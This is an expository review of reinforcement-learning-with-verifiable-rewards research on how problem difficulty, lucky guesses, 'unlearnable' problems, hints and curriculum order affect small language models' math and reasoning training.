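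The researchers then tracked a model over 58 steps of training on this problem alone. Its average response on the test problems shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7, mostly within the first 20 steps. Accuracy fell afterwards, from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC. The model had learned to answer without working through the problem, even where doing so would have helped. Because the responses shortened first, the researchers suggest watching response length as an early warning of falling accuracy.

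Wang, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of rewarding a flawed attempt by changing only the stored answer to the wind problem. The more precise answer is 12.7, but the dataset has 12.8, and training with either gave a MATH-500 score between 73% and 75%. With a stored answer of 929725, which the model never produced, the score was 64.4%, about what varied output alone achieves. The score was lower still, at 57.0%, with a stored answer of 4, which the untrained model sometimes reached by mistake.

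The wind problem also shows why a low pass rate alone doesn't make a problem harmful. Before training, the model gave 12.8 in 6.3% of its attempts, so the eight-attempt test would more often than not have classified the problem as hard. But the model usually got every step right before the final cube root. The rewarded attempts were mostly sound reasoning with an imprecise last figure, and reinforcing them did no visible damage.

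Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, put the general point into a formula. Let r be the chance that the model reaches the right answer by reasoning, and g the chance that it gets there some other way when reasoning fails. The pass rate is then

pass rate = r + (1 − r) × g

GRPO computes the advantage from the number of passes alone, so it can't distinguish passes that come from reasoning from those that come from lucky guesses. If a model solves a four-option question by reasoning 10% of the time and otherwise guesses with a 25% chance of being right, reasoning accounts for only 31% of its passes.

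Open questions are easier to answer by guessing than they look. By their count, 56% of the MATH training problems have an answer from a limited set, and 24% have a whole-number answer from −10 to 10. On one of the latter, a model picking at random among those 21 numbers would have a 32% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. Real guesses are not uniform, and a model that favors common answers could do better.

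Their remedy gives every pass the same advantage, however rare it is, and scales the failures to balance the passes. After training on MATH with it, a half-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% on four benchmarks with limited answer sets, against 38.5% with GRPO. On four benchmarks with open answers, the two methods were about equal. The result is suggestive at best, because DAPO still gives rare passes extra weight and reached 42.8% on the limited-answer benchmarks. The remedy also has the opposite problem, because it gives rare failures extra weight. If 15 of 16 rollouts pass, the single failure gets 15 times the weight of each pass.

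There is a serious argument that lucky successes should wash out. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average, provided that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose a share c of the rollouts reason soundly. If a sound rollout passes with probability α and an unsound one with probability β, the mean reward is cα + (1 − c)β. Subtracting this from α and dividing by the standard deviation σ gives

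expected advantage of a sound rollout = (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

This is positive whenever α exceeds β, and it is largest when sound rollouts are rare. Over a whole training set, α surely exceeds β most of the time, which helps explain why RLVR works at all.

On a very hard problem, though, c may be so small that no group contains a sound rollout. Every comparison is then between unsound attempts, and the update favours whichever kind passes more often. If bare answers pass 5% of the time and long, confused derivations 1%, the model moves towards bare answers. The theorem still holds, but it describes sound rollouts, and none are sampled. A mixed training set gives some protection that a hard-only set doesn't, because it also includes problems on which reasoning earns more reward, and updates on those problems favour reasoning.

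### Six other ways for a hard problem to go wrong

The difficulty study lists further types of failure among its harmful hard problems, each with one example. All six are simple word problems.

- **Misunderstood goal.** A girl must make up the sit-ups she missed on two days. The model adds up what she has done and concludes that she needs none, while the correct answer is 59.
- **Wrong stored answer.** A question asks for the cost of pills over 14 days. The model correctly finds $574, but the stored answer is 41, the cost for one day.
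- **Missing last step.** The model works out that 64 weasels and 32 rabbits remain, and gives both numbers instead of their sum.
- **Calculation error.** The model sets up a subtraction correctly and reports 14 instead of 526.
- **Inconsistent format.** The model writes a price as both 18 and 18.00.
- **Logical error.** The model misreads how several exam marks relate to each other, and gets 530 instead of 296.

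The paper presents these as examples of how flawed patterns earn rewards, but in most of them the printed answer doesn't match the stored one and would earn nothing. They are better evidence of why a model fails a problem than of what it learns from the rare passes. Two of the six also involve faults in the data or the checking. In the pills problem, as in the altered wind problem, only a wrong answer earns the reward. The problems labeled "hard" therefore include some with dataset errors as well as some with difficult mathematics.

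### Changes inside the model

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see what each kind of training changed. This is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Many of these features respond to a recognizable kind of word or step. Theirs has 24,576 features and is designed to favour ones that stay active over several neighbouring tokens. The researchers trained it on the full-data model, then applied it unchanged to the models trained on easy, medium and hard problems. They scored features highly if they were active on a list of reasoning words and inactive elsewhere.

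Easy problems strengthened features linked to finishing quickly, such as those that respond to an equals sign just before a result or to statements like "There are 9 such numbers". The model's answers also became shorter. Medium problems strengthened features for carrying out a solution, including one for verbs like "substituting" and "simplifying". Hard problems weakened more of the existing reasoning features than easy or medium problems did. The features that hard problems strengthened most responded to words like "therefore", "so" and "is", which fill out an explanation whether or not it is valid.

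Hard problems look the most productive by another count, however. The researchers searched for features whose reasoning score rose clearly under one kind of training but not under the other two. They found 35 for hard problems, five for easy and four for medium, and they describe hard problems as mechanistically rich.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The score depends on which words a feature responds to, so text that only sounds like an argument can raise it. A few of the 35 features promote words that suggest real deduction, such as "implies", "assume" and "achievable". The researchers acknowledge that the others promote rare words and are most likely statistical artifacts. The count therefore can't show that hard problems taught the model 35 new ways to reason.

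The researchers also used the features as a training signal, to adjust the weight of individual tokens and to rank the rollouts in zero-variance groups. With this signal, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4, close to its average after training on medium problems. They warn that such a signal could also reward text that only resembles reasoning.

### Rewriting hard problems backwards

If a hard problem is harmful because so few honest attempts succeed, making it easier might make it useful. The study's method replaces one number in the problem with an unknown z, states the original answer as a fact, and asks for z. In one example, a and b are the roots of x² − mx + 2 = 0, and the original problem asks for q = (a + 1/b)(b + 1/a), which is 9/2. The rewritten problem replaces the constant term 2 with z, states that q is 9/2, and asks for z. Because the method has two ways of wording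 the question, a problem containing n numbers yields up to 2n new problems.

The researchers rewrote the whole hard set this way and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the rewritten set. In the table, Minerva is a set of undergraduate science problems and OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad problems.

| Training problems | AMC | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
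| All | 40.96 | 72.20 | 10.00 | 25.37 | 34.82 | 36.67 |
| Hard | 39.76 | 65.00 | 3.33 | 15.81 | 30.65 | 30.91 |
| Hard, rewritten | 43.37 | 68.40 | 13.33 | 26.47 | 32.74 | 36.86 |

Training on the rewritten problems gave an average score six points higher than training on the originals, and about the same as training on the full data. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the three scores on it correspond to three, one and four solved, so the gains on Minerva and MATH-500 are stronger evidence.

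The middle row is probably a copying error. Its five scores are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for the model before any training, while the other results for hard-only training average 31.88. Correcting the row would shrink the gain from rewriting to about five points but would not change the conclusion.

It is less clear whether the model learned the intended mathematics. The answer to a rewritten question is always a number from the original text, often a small one such as 1 or 2 that is easy to guess, so some of the extra rewards may have gone to guesses. Rewriting can also create faulty questions. In the example above, z + 2 + 1/z must equal 9/2, which is true for both z = 2 and z = 1/2, but the stored answer is 2, so the verifier would reject a correct answer of 1/2. The researchers didn't rewrite the medium problems, so the comparison can't separate the value of the hard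 material from the value of having many more questions.

### Stronger models on easier tasks

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, reached the opposite conclusion. They ranked problems by how often a model solved them in five or ten attempts, then trained on the easiest, middle or hardest tenth, or on a random tenth. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, every model improved most when trained on the hardest tenth.

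| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +3.5 | +26.7 | +29.5 | +34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | +8.3 | +24.3 | +34.9 | +39.4 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | +14.9 | +28.5 | +36.2 | +37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +36.5 | +39.4 | +39.4 | +40.3 |

The two studies disagree mostly because they define "hard" differently. In the difficulty study, a hard problem is one that a small model failed eight times out of eight. Here, it is one from the lower end of a set of grade-school exercises, given to stronger models. For Phi-4, 40% of the training steps on the hardest tenth had both passes and failures, against 7% on the easiest. The hardest tenth behaved more like the medium problems in the difficulty study, and the model soon stopped learning from the easiest tenth. Across models and tasks, the share of steps with mixed results accounted for about two thirds of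 the variation in improvement.

Some of the gain may again come from learning the answer format. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 409 of 1,000 GSM8K problems less than a quarter of the time, which is surprisingly poor for a model of its ability. The evidence that training on hard problems also helps on much harder tests is weak. Of 15 AIME 2025 problems, Qwen3-4B solved five within eight attempts before training and six after training on the hardest tenth.

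*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) supports a compromise between the two results. In runs with three random seeds, moving from medium to moderately harder problems beat staying with medium ones, but moving to even harder problems consistently lowered performance. Training therefore seems to work best on problems that the model solves somewhat less than half the time, but much more often than problems where almost every pass is accidental.

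It is an open question how well the difficulty study's figures carry over to large models. Its models have at most 7 billion parameters, its clear results come from one model family, and all its problems are mathematical. Different problems would also be hard for a larger model. The study measures success in a single attempt, but training on hard problems alone can raise pass@k, as a later section discusses.

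## Hard problems that are rewarded but not learned

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, report that on many hard problems, the model earns occasional rewards during training but still almost never succeeds at the end. GRPO gives those rare passes large positive advantages, which should have raised the pass rate. A reply published four months later questions both the label "unlearnable" and how the problems were chosen.

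### The claim

Chen, He and Zhao trained three small models using GRPO with dynamic sampling and eight rollouts per problem. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on MATH problems from difficulty levels 1 to 4 out of 5, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on levels 3 to 5, and Qwen2.5-3B on most of DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems.

In this study, a problem is easy if the model solves it at least 10% of the time before training, and hard otherwise. A hard problem is learnable if its reward rises steadily during training. It is unlearnable if it earns at least one reward during training but the final model solves it in at most three of 32 attempts (under 10%). The study sets aside the hard problems that never earn a reward.

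To reduce noise, the researchers trained each model three times. They counted a problem as learnable or unlearnable only if it was classified the same way in all three runs, and set it aside if it went unrewarded in any run. The table gives shares of the hard problems. The last column is the remainder, whose classification differed between runs.

| Model | Unlearnable | Learnable | Unrewarded in at least one run | Runs disagreed |
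|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% | 21.9% |

Between 41% and 54% of the problems with a consistent label were unlearnable. With longer training, the reward on some of them rose sharply, but validation accuracy fell at the same time, which looks more like memorizing than learning.

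### Explanations that failed

A shortage of passing rollouts doesn't seem to fully explain why these problems go unlearned. Chen and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts per problem and kept one that passed and seven that failed. If the current model had produced no pass, they reused one from an earlier step. This slowed learning on the learnable problems, as expected, but the gap between the learnable and unlearnable problems remained. Training on the unlearnable problems alone, with groups of 64 rollouts, didn't meaningfully raise their average reward either.

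In another experiment, the half-billion-parameter model trained to reproduce 800 correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. Of these, 200 were solutions to unlearnable problems. The smaller model improved on the easy and learnable problems but hardly at all on the unlearnable ones. This is stronger evidence than the sampling experiments provide, because the model no longer had to find the solutions itself.

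The experiments did not support a second explanation, that the optimizer causes the gap. GRPO's limit on step size and its KL term might suppress correct solutions to unlearnable problems if those solutions were unusually improbable. But these solutions were about as probable as correct solutions to other problems, and the limit on step size affected them about equally often. Loosening the limit or removing the KL term left the gap unchanged. The experiments also showed no sign that updates from failed rollouts cancelled those from successful ones.

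### Gradient similarity and bad reasoning

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents these problems badly before RLVR begins. Their main evidence is gradient similarity.

A gradient lists a small proposed change for each adjustable number in the model. For each problem, the researchers averaged the gradients of the correct rollouts to find the direction in which learning that problem would move the model. They compared these directions for pairs of problems using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If the similarity is high, a step that helps with one problem should also help with the other.

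For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the easy problems had very similar gradients, with cosine similarities above 0.7. The gradients of the unlearnable problems were much less similar to those of the rest of the training set and to one another. Progress on other problems would therefore help the model little with these, and the model would have to learn each one almost separately.

Problems that look alike to a person can also have quite different gradients. One unlearnable problem asks for the positive integer x for which x(x+1)(x+2)(x+3) + 1 = 379². GPT-5 wrote five variants, including one that changes only the variable's letter and the number, from 379 to 991. The same method solves both, because the left side is the square of x² + 3x + 1. Yet the reported gradient similarity between this problem and its variants was 0.30.

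Training on such variants, or on simpler subproblems, barely improved performance on the originals. The model learned the subproblems faster than the original learnable problems but didn't put the steps together. The slight gains after 60 steps were probably overfitting, since pass@16 on the validation set had been falling since step 20.

As a second piece of evidence, GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind correct answers from 0 to 5 and gave substantially lower scores on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones. In one example, a boy earns $1 for his first hour of babysitting, $2 for the second and so on up to $6, after which the cycle starts again. The question is how much he earns in 39 hours. The model adds up the first eight hours and gets 22 instead of 24, adds 11 twice because of more wrong sums, and multiplies the resulting 44 by three to get 132, which happens to be the correct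 answer.

Rewarding that rollout can't teach the model to count complete cycles. As with the lucky successes in the previous section, the reward reinforces a method that fails elsewhere. Reasoning quality improved early in training on the learnable problems but stayed low on many of the unlearnable ones. Bad rollouts could explain the slow learning without any special defect in how the model represents the problems, but the failed imitation experiment suggests they aren't the only cause.

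Chen and colleagues suggest that the remedy is mid-training, a stage of further text prediction between the original training and RLVR. Two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had been mid-trained on 20 billion tokens showed higher gradient similarity on hard problems. The comparison measured only similarity, so it doesn't establish that RLVR would then succeed on those problems.

### The problems do improve

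In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, researchers at the University of Dhaka repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 MATH problems, using the published groups and five training runs. For every 100 training steps, the average reward rose by 0.38 on easy problems, 0.112 on learnable ones and 0.042 (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.059) on unlearnable ones. The model therefore did improve on the unlearnable problems, at a little over a third of the rate for learnable ones.

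The two papers conflict less on this point than their titles suggest. The original definition counts a problem as unlearnable if its final pass rate is below 10%, so a problem that rises from 3% to 7% would qualify despite having improved. In the slope measurements, problems drop out of the average whenever all the responses in their group get the same reward, so the average doesn't follow a fixed set of problems. The Dhaka researchers give this as their reason for not relying on final reward levels, but it could distort the slopes too.

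Their runs were smaller than the originals, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per response instead of 5,120 and 12 passes through the data instead of 50. The exact rates may therefore not carry over to the original set-up.

They also checked whether unlearnable problems improved slowly because they took part in fewer updates. On average, an unlearnable problem had a mixed group in 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for a learnable problem and 5.26 for an easy one. But 35 of the 156 problems in this analysis improved slowly despite having mixed groups in at least as many steps as the average learnable problem, so a shortage of updates explains only part of the difference. The researchers hadn't kept the text of the rollouts, so they couldn't test whether bad reasoning explained the rest.

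### An unstable list

The stronger criticism is that which problems get the label depends on the rule for combining runs. The published rule drops a problem if it goes unrewarded in any run, which leaves 74 problems. Dropping a problem only if it goes unrewarded in every run leaves 228.

Adding runs under the published rule makes the list shorter without making it more accurate. Suppose a hard problem has an 80% chance of earning at least one reward in a run. Its chance of doing so in every run is 51% with three runs and 33% with five, though the problem is the same. A problem with a pass rate near 10% also has to fall below the threshold in every run. With enough runs, almost no problem would meet both conditions. Of the 218 problems that the Dhaka researchers excluded as unrewarded after five runs, the model later solved 116 at least once in 128 attempts.

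Some disagreement between runs is expected because training is random and produces a slightly different model each time. To separate this from measurement noise, the researchers tested one unchanged model twice, with 32 attempts per problem each time, and after each test listed the problems it solved in at most 10% of attempts. They measured agreement as the share of problems on either list that appeared on both. Agreement was 0.80 for the unchanged model and 0.75 for models from different training runs, so measurement noise alone produced about 81% as much disagreement as comparing separately trained models.

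The gradient evidence is also affected by how many correct rollouts each problem has. In 200 attempts, the model typically produced eight correct rollouts on an unlearnable problem and 65 on an easy one. Averaging over only eight leaves more random variation, which differs between problems and so lowers their measured similarity. Similarity within the easy group was 2.3 times as high as within the unlearnable group. With 11 correct rollouts for every problem, the ratio fell to 1.5, with a confidence interval of 1.26 to 1.88. Only 28 of 71 unlearnable problems had enough correct rollouts for this test, and these were the easier ones.

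The correction probably overstates the original study's error, because that study sampled 1,000 rollouts per problem and so averaged over a larger number of correct ones. A gap remains even after the correction.

### How many attempts a label needs

If a model's true pass rate on a problem is 5%, eight attempts will all fail about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), making the problem look impossible. Two independent tests of eight attempts would disagree 45% of the time, with at least one success in one test and none in the other. The table gives the chance of seeing no success in other cases.

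| True pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

The reliability of a whole list also depends on how many problems lie near the threshold. The Dhaka researchers estimated the spread of true pass rates from 128 attempts per problem, then calculated how well two independently made lists would agree. The predicted agreement is 0.63 with eight attempts per problem and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.80 would take about 40 attempts, 0.90 would take 242, and 0.95 would take 2,111. The figures of 242 and 2,111 are extrapolations beyond the data.

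Before measuring, the researchers recorded predictions of 0.81 for 40 attempts and 0.84 for 64. They found 0.85 and 0.87, within the stated margins. The numbers are specific to this model, this set of problems and the 10% threshold, but the same calculation works for others.

Agreement also depends on how the attempts are used. Using all 128 attempts for one estimate gave an agreement of 0.88. Splitting them into four tests of 32, and keeping a problem on the list only if it was rated hard in all four, gave 0.79. A developer with results from several tests should therefore add up the passes instead of combining the yes-or-no labels.

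The token limit also affects the labels. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on problems that a smaller model didn't always solve. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens reduced the share of problems that gpt-oss-120b failed in all eight attempts from 33.1% to 10.6%. At the lower limit, it had failed many of these problems only because it ran out of tokens.

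### Making never-solved problems reachable

Some problems remain too hard for the model however carefully the developer measures them. Several recent methods temporarily make such problems easier, so that the model produces passing attempts to learn from.

Lu and colleagues took 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in all eight attempts without running out of tokens. For each problem, they generated a simpler subproblem that needed some of the same reasoning steps, and showed the model the subproblem's worked solution. They used another model to check that this example didn't give away the solution to the original problem. With the example, gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average accuracy was 46.9%.

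Some problems that the model failed in all eight attempts could be solved without hints if it tried again. In a separate sample of about 1,250 such problems, the unchanged model solved 9.5% at least once in fresh attempts. With hints, it solved a far larger share. But this experiment involved no training, so it shows only what the model could do with help. It also doesn't contradict the failed subproblem training described above, which used a model about 240 times smaller and gave it no worked example when it attempted the original problem.

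Lu and colleagues create training problems by breaking each hard problem into simpler parts, having strong models write harder versions of those parts, and combining these into new problems. They keep those that gpt-oss-120b solves in one to seven of eight attempts. After training on them, the model solved 25.0% of the roughly 1,250 original problems at least once, compared with 9.5% from fresh attempts alone. Training on variants that a strong model wrote directly reached 23.2%, so the more elaborate procedure added little on the originals. It did better on eight mathematics benchmarks, raising the average from 61.2% to 69.8% with a 16,000-token limit. With 32,000 tokens, the gain over the untrained model shrank to 1.5 points, which suggests that much of the improvement came from finishing sooner. But on a harder set of 47 competition problems, the gain was still about 11 points at the longer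 limit.

In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) rewrite an open problem as a multiple-choice question with four options, then one with ten, and then a fill-in-the-blank question that reveals part of the answer. If the answer is 101, the hint might show a 1 followed by two blanks. Once the model gets a version right at least half the time, it moves on to the next, and eventually to the original problem. It always has to write out the full answer instead of an option's letter, which is meant to help the learning carry over to the original problem.

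The training problems were ones that Qwen3-4B had failed in all 64 attempts. After training on versions rewritten in easier formats, Qwen solved 10.1% of such problems in their original form, and Llama-3.2-3B solved 8.6%. Ordinary GRPO on the hard problems brought Qwen to 6.4% and left Llama at zero. Qwen's AIME 2024 score was 46.9% before training. It fell to 31.9% after ordinary GRPO and rose to 51.7% after training on the rewritten problems. The easier formats contain all or part of the answer, so some of the gain on the hard problems may come from memorization. The AIME score is better evidence that Qwen learned something general.

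A third method gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and lets it finish. The longer this prefix, the easier the problem. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts the length throughout training to keep the average success rate near 50%. For example, if the model succeeded 70% of the time with 60% of the solution and 60% of the time with 50% of it, extrapolating in a straight line would give 40% as the length for a 50% success rate. The method changes the length by at most five percentage points at a time, so it would go to 45% first. Harder problems get somewhat longer prefixes than easier ones, and all prefixes shrink to nothing in the last fifth of training. The update leaves out the supplied text, so the model learns only from what it writes itself. POPE, a related method covered in a later section, instead uses the shortest prefix that produces any success.

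With the same training compute, this method reached 2.1 times the accuracy of GRPO on hard problems held out from training for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and 1.6 times for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The compute comparison excludes the attempts needed to set the initial prefix lengths. The method also needs a full written solution to every problem, whereas *Cog-DRIFT* needs only the final answer.

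Beliaev chose training problems by difficulty rating, so the model could already solve some of them. Chen, He and Zhao singled out problems on which the model earns rewards without improving, but none of the three studies of hints, new formats and prefixes did, so it is unknown whether these methods would speed up learning on such problems. Prefixes seem the most promising, because they can replace a lucky calculation with the start of a sound one.

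### Deleting a problem after one test

Both studies support the claim that models improve much more slowly on some hard problems than on others, even when their attempts earn rewards. There is only weak evidence that these problems can't be learned or that a short test can identify them. Their gradients seem less similar to those of other problems, but this may be a symptom of poor reasoning in the few attempts that pass rather than the cause of slow learning. The reanalysis also used only one model, with half a billion parameters.

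Because the labels are noisy, a developer who deletes every problem with no success in eight attempts will also delete some that the model can sometimes solve. This filter removes 66% of problems with a true pass rate of 5%, although each would give a mixed group of eight, with both successes and failures, about a third of the time. Retesting the failures and deleting a problem only after 16 failed attempts reduces the loss to 44%. Dynamic sampling avoids this loss because it never permanently deletes a problem.

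Keeping every unsolved problem also has a drawback, because many are faulty. Of the 8,922 problems that Qwen3-4B failed in all 64 attempts, GPT-5.4 judged about a third to be incomplete or unanswerable. *Cog-DRIFT* kept only the 958 on which GPT-5.4's majority answer matched the stored one. This stricter check also removes sound problems that GPT-5.4 gets wrong. A long run of failures is therefore a good reason to inspect a problem, or to try it with a hint, before deciding whether to delete it.

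Mistakes in the labels may still affect the trained model less than they affect claims about particular problems. The Dhaka researchers compared two ways of choosing which hard problems to remove. One discarded 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other 27.6%, but the resulting models differed by less than one point in accuracy. The experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size.

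## Does the order from easy to hard matter?

After choosing a set of training problems, a developer has to decide when the model sees each one. A curriculum is a rule for deciding this, and the usual one runs from easy to hard. The alternative is uniform mixing, where every batch is a random sample of the whole set.

In RLVR, a model learns nothing from problems it never solves, so it helps to start with easy problems, which can train the model until it is able to solve harder ones. But the model may also lose some of what it learned from the easy problems when it moves on to hard ones.

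### A test with two kinds of difficulty

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, trained a small 107-million-parameter model from scratch so that they knew everything it had seen before RLVR. Its training data were computer-generated stories in which people give, sell, lend, break and repair objects, with facts about who is related to whom scattered among these events.

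The stories vary in difficulty in two ways. Reasoning depth, from 1 to 10, is the number of events that affect the object in question. Environment complexity, from 1 to 6, is how much other material surrounds those events. At complexity level 1, a story has one chain of events and five to eight people. At level 6, it has 18 to 25 people and five chains that repeatedly cross. A model can fail a deep problem by losing track of the events partway through, and a complex one by following the wrong object.

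Most of the questions are deductive or abductive. In a deductive question, the model has to work forwards through the events, for example to find out who has an ivory chess piece at the end. In an abductive question, the generator removes one event or starting fact from the story, and the model has to infer what is missing. A smaller number test whether the model can infer a rule about family relationships or complete an analogy.

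Before RLVR, the model's training covered only depths 1 to 4 at complexity levels 1 and 2. The researchers then ran GRPO with 15 data recipes, each with 220,000 problems spread evenly over some of the 60 combinations of depth and complexity. One recipe used only combinations covered in the earlier training. Four varied the complexity of shallow stories, four varied the depth of simple ones, two increased depth and complexity together, and four covered a broad mixture.

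The reward was 1 for a correct answer with correct written steps, 0.2 for a correct answer with a faulty step, and 0 for a wrong answer. A solution counts toward the test scores only if both its answer and its steps are right.

Training on a wider range of stories improved scores considerably. One recipe combined shallow stories of every complexity with simple stories of every depth. With the same number of training problems, it scored 5.5 points higher than the recipe with only the shallow stories and 7.2 points higher than the recipe with only the simple ones.

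### Uniform mixing against staged training

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of order by dividing training into stages while keeping the problems and the budget fixed. On the complexity axis, the easy-to-hard schedule used levels 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 6, and the hard-to-easy schedule reversed the stages. They also ran both schedules on the depth axis. The table shows how many points of pass@1 each schedule lost compared with uniform mixing.

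| Schedule and questions | Complexity axis | Depth axis |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard, all questions | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Hard to easy, all questions | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Easy to hard, deductive only | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| Easy to hard, abductive only | 5.3 | 10.1 |

Uniform mixing also beat the easy-to-hard schedule on pass@128, by 3.2 and 6.8 points, so its advantage went beyond solving the same problems more reliably. Splitting training into more stages, each with one difficulty level, did worse than using three stages. On the questions about family relationships and the analogies, the order changed the results by less than one point.

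The hard-to-easy schedule lost less than the easy-to-hard one on both axes, which counts against the idea that easy problems have to come first to lay a foundation. However, the model had already learned the easiest region before RLVR began, so every schedule started with some foundation.

Both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy training shifted the gains towards the problems trained last. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to recency, because later updates can overwrite the effects of earlier ones. For example, one of the 15 recipes covered every combination of depth and complexity except the region the model had started from. After training, pass@128 on abductive problems from that region was 17.9 points lower than before RLVR, although the model had practised harder versions of the same task.

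A common remedy is replay, which mixes some earlier problems into the later stages. The researchers added 20% replay to the three-stage schedules. It helped mainly on the easier problems, up to about depth 5 or complexity level 3, and made little consistent difference on the harder ones. They don't give an average score for this result. In the last of three equal stages, problems from the two earlier stages make up 20% of the training data, compared with two thirds in a uniform mix, so more replay might recover more of the loss.

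These comparisons use only one training run per schedule. The 95% confidence interval for the 6.1-point gap is 5.7 to 6.5, which accounts for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. Zhu and colleagues warn against treating gaps of a few points as robust. They tested the schedules only on the 107-million-parameter model.

The fixed budget may explain why other researchers have reported better results with curricula. According to Zhu and colleagues, the papers on three such methods (VCRL, Re-Schedule and E2H Reasoner) reported gains over unordered training but did not hold the total budget equal. With a fixed budget, each stage is short, and the model spends part of it adapting to the new problems. With longer stages, the benefits of a curriculum might outweigh the training time spent adapting.

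### Deductive and abductive skills

Across all 15 recipes and 60 combinations, gains on deductive problems correlated with gains on abductive problems at 0.40, so either one accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.62 among the recipes that varied depth and only 0.17 among the broad mixtures. The researchers suggest that the two skills move together because an abductive problem contains deductive steps. To find a missing event, the model has to work out the object's state before and after the gap.

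Even so, deductive and abductive skills generalized very differently. Deductive gains on combinations outside the training data were roughly 50% to 70% as large as those inside it. Abductive gains didn't carry over, and for six of the ten recipes tested, pass@128 on abductive problems outside the training region fell below its level before RLVR. This may be why staged training on the depth axis hurt performance more on abductive problems than on deductive ones, since each stage gives no direct practice on most of the difficulty range.

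### How an unordered mix orders itself

Uniform mixing works only if hard problems become solvable without anyone ordering the training problems by difficulty. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. Every batch contains problems of all difficulties, but at first only the easier ones give a useful signal. Learning from them makes slightly harder problems solvable, which then give a useful signal too. The online filters described earlier impose a similar progression, because the problems they select get harder as the model improves.

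The researchers prove this for a simplified task, in which a model applies a chain of L operations to a starting state and the verifier checks only the final state. The model can already perform any single operation. RLVR has to teach it which operation to look up at each step. Let Δ be the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated one, which is close to the chance of getting a step right. If there are many possible states, then approximately

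success rate = Δᴸ

size of the update ∝ Δᴸ × (1 − Δ)

The factor Δᴸ makes the update tiny when a long chain almost never succeeds, and the factor 1 − Δ shrinks it again once the model has almost nothing left to learn. The table gives the success rate for chains of three lengths, assuming the same Δ for each.

| Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 3.5% | 0.004% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
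| 0.97 | 86% | 63% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 64% |

When Δ is 0.80, chains of 45 steps almost never succeed, but chains of five steps succeed a third of the time and push Δ upwards. By 0.90, chains of 15 steps succeed often enough to contribute, and they can raise Δ until chains of 45 steps contribute too. If the training set had no chains of 15 steps, the five-step chains would have to raise Δ that far alone, while their own signal was fading. Moving from short chains to long ones is harder in the researchers' model than in the table, because a longer prompt spreads the model's attention over more operations and so lowers Δ.

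### Gaps in the ladder

The main theorems concern a training set in which each length is R times the one before. They measure the plateau between two lengths, which is the time from 99% success on the shorter one to 1% success on the longer one. Let d be the number of possible states, η the step size, M the greatest length in the set and C a constant that reflects how sharply the model has learned the single operations. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the plateaus are

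large gaps: about (M/η) × d^(C − 1)

moderate gaps: at most (M/η) × d^(C − 1 − C²/(C + R))

"Large" means that R grows without limit as the number of states grows, and "moderate" means it stays below some constant. A smooth ladder therefore shortens each plateau by a factor of at least d^(C²/(C + R)). If C were 6, this minimum would be d^4.5 when each length is double the last, and d³ when each is six times the last. Once the model starts to solve the longer problems, it masters them quickly in both cases, so training with large gaps alternates between long plateaus and sudden jumps.

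Even with large gaps, the model eventually learns to solve the longer problems. It keeps improving during a plateau because the shorter problems, which it already solves more than 99% of the time, still provide a weak training signal. In this theory, a filter that permanently removed mastered problems would remove the signal the model needs to learn the longer ones.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on multiplication, where longer numbers make harder problems. They ran GRPO for 1,000 updates with eight rollouts per prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but scored zero throughout when trained only on five-digit numbers.

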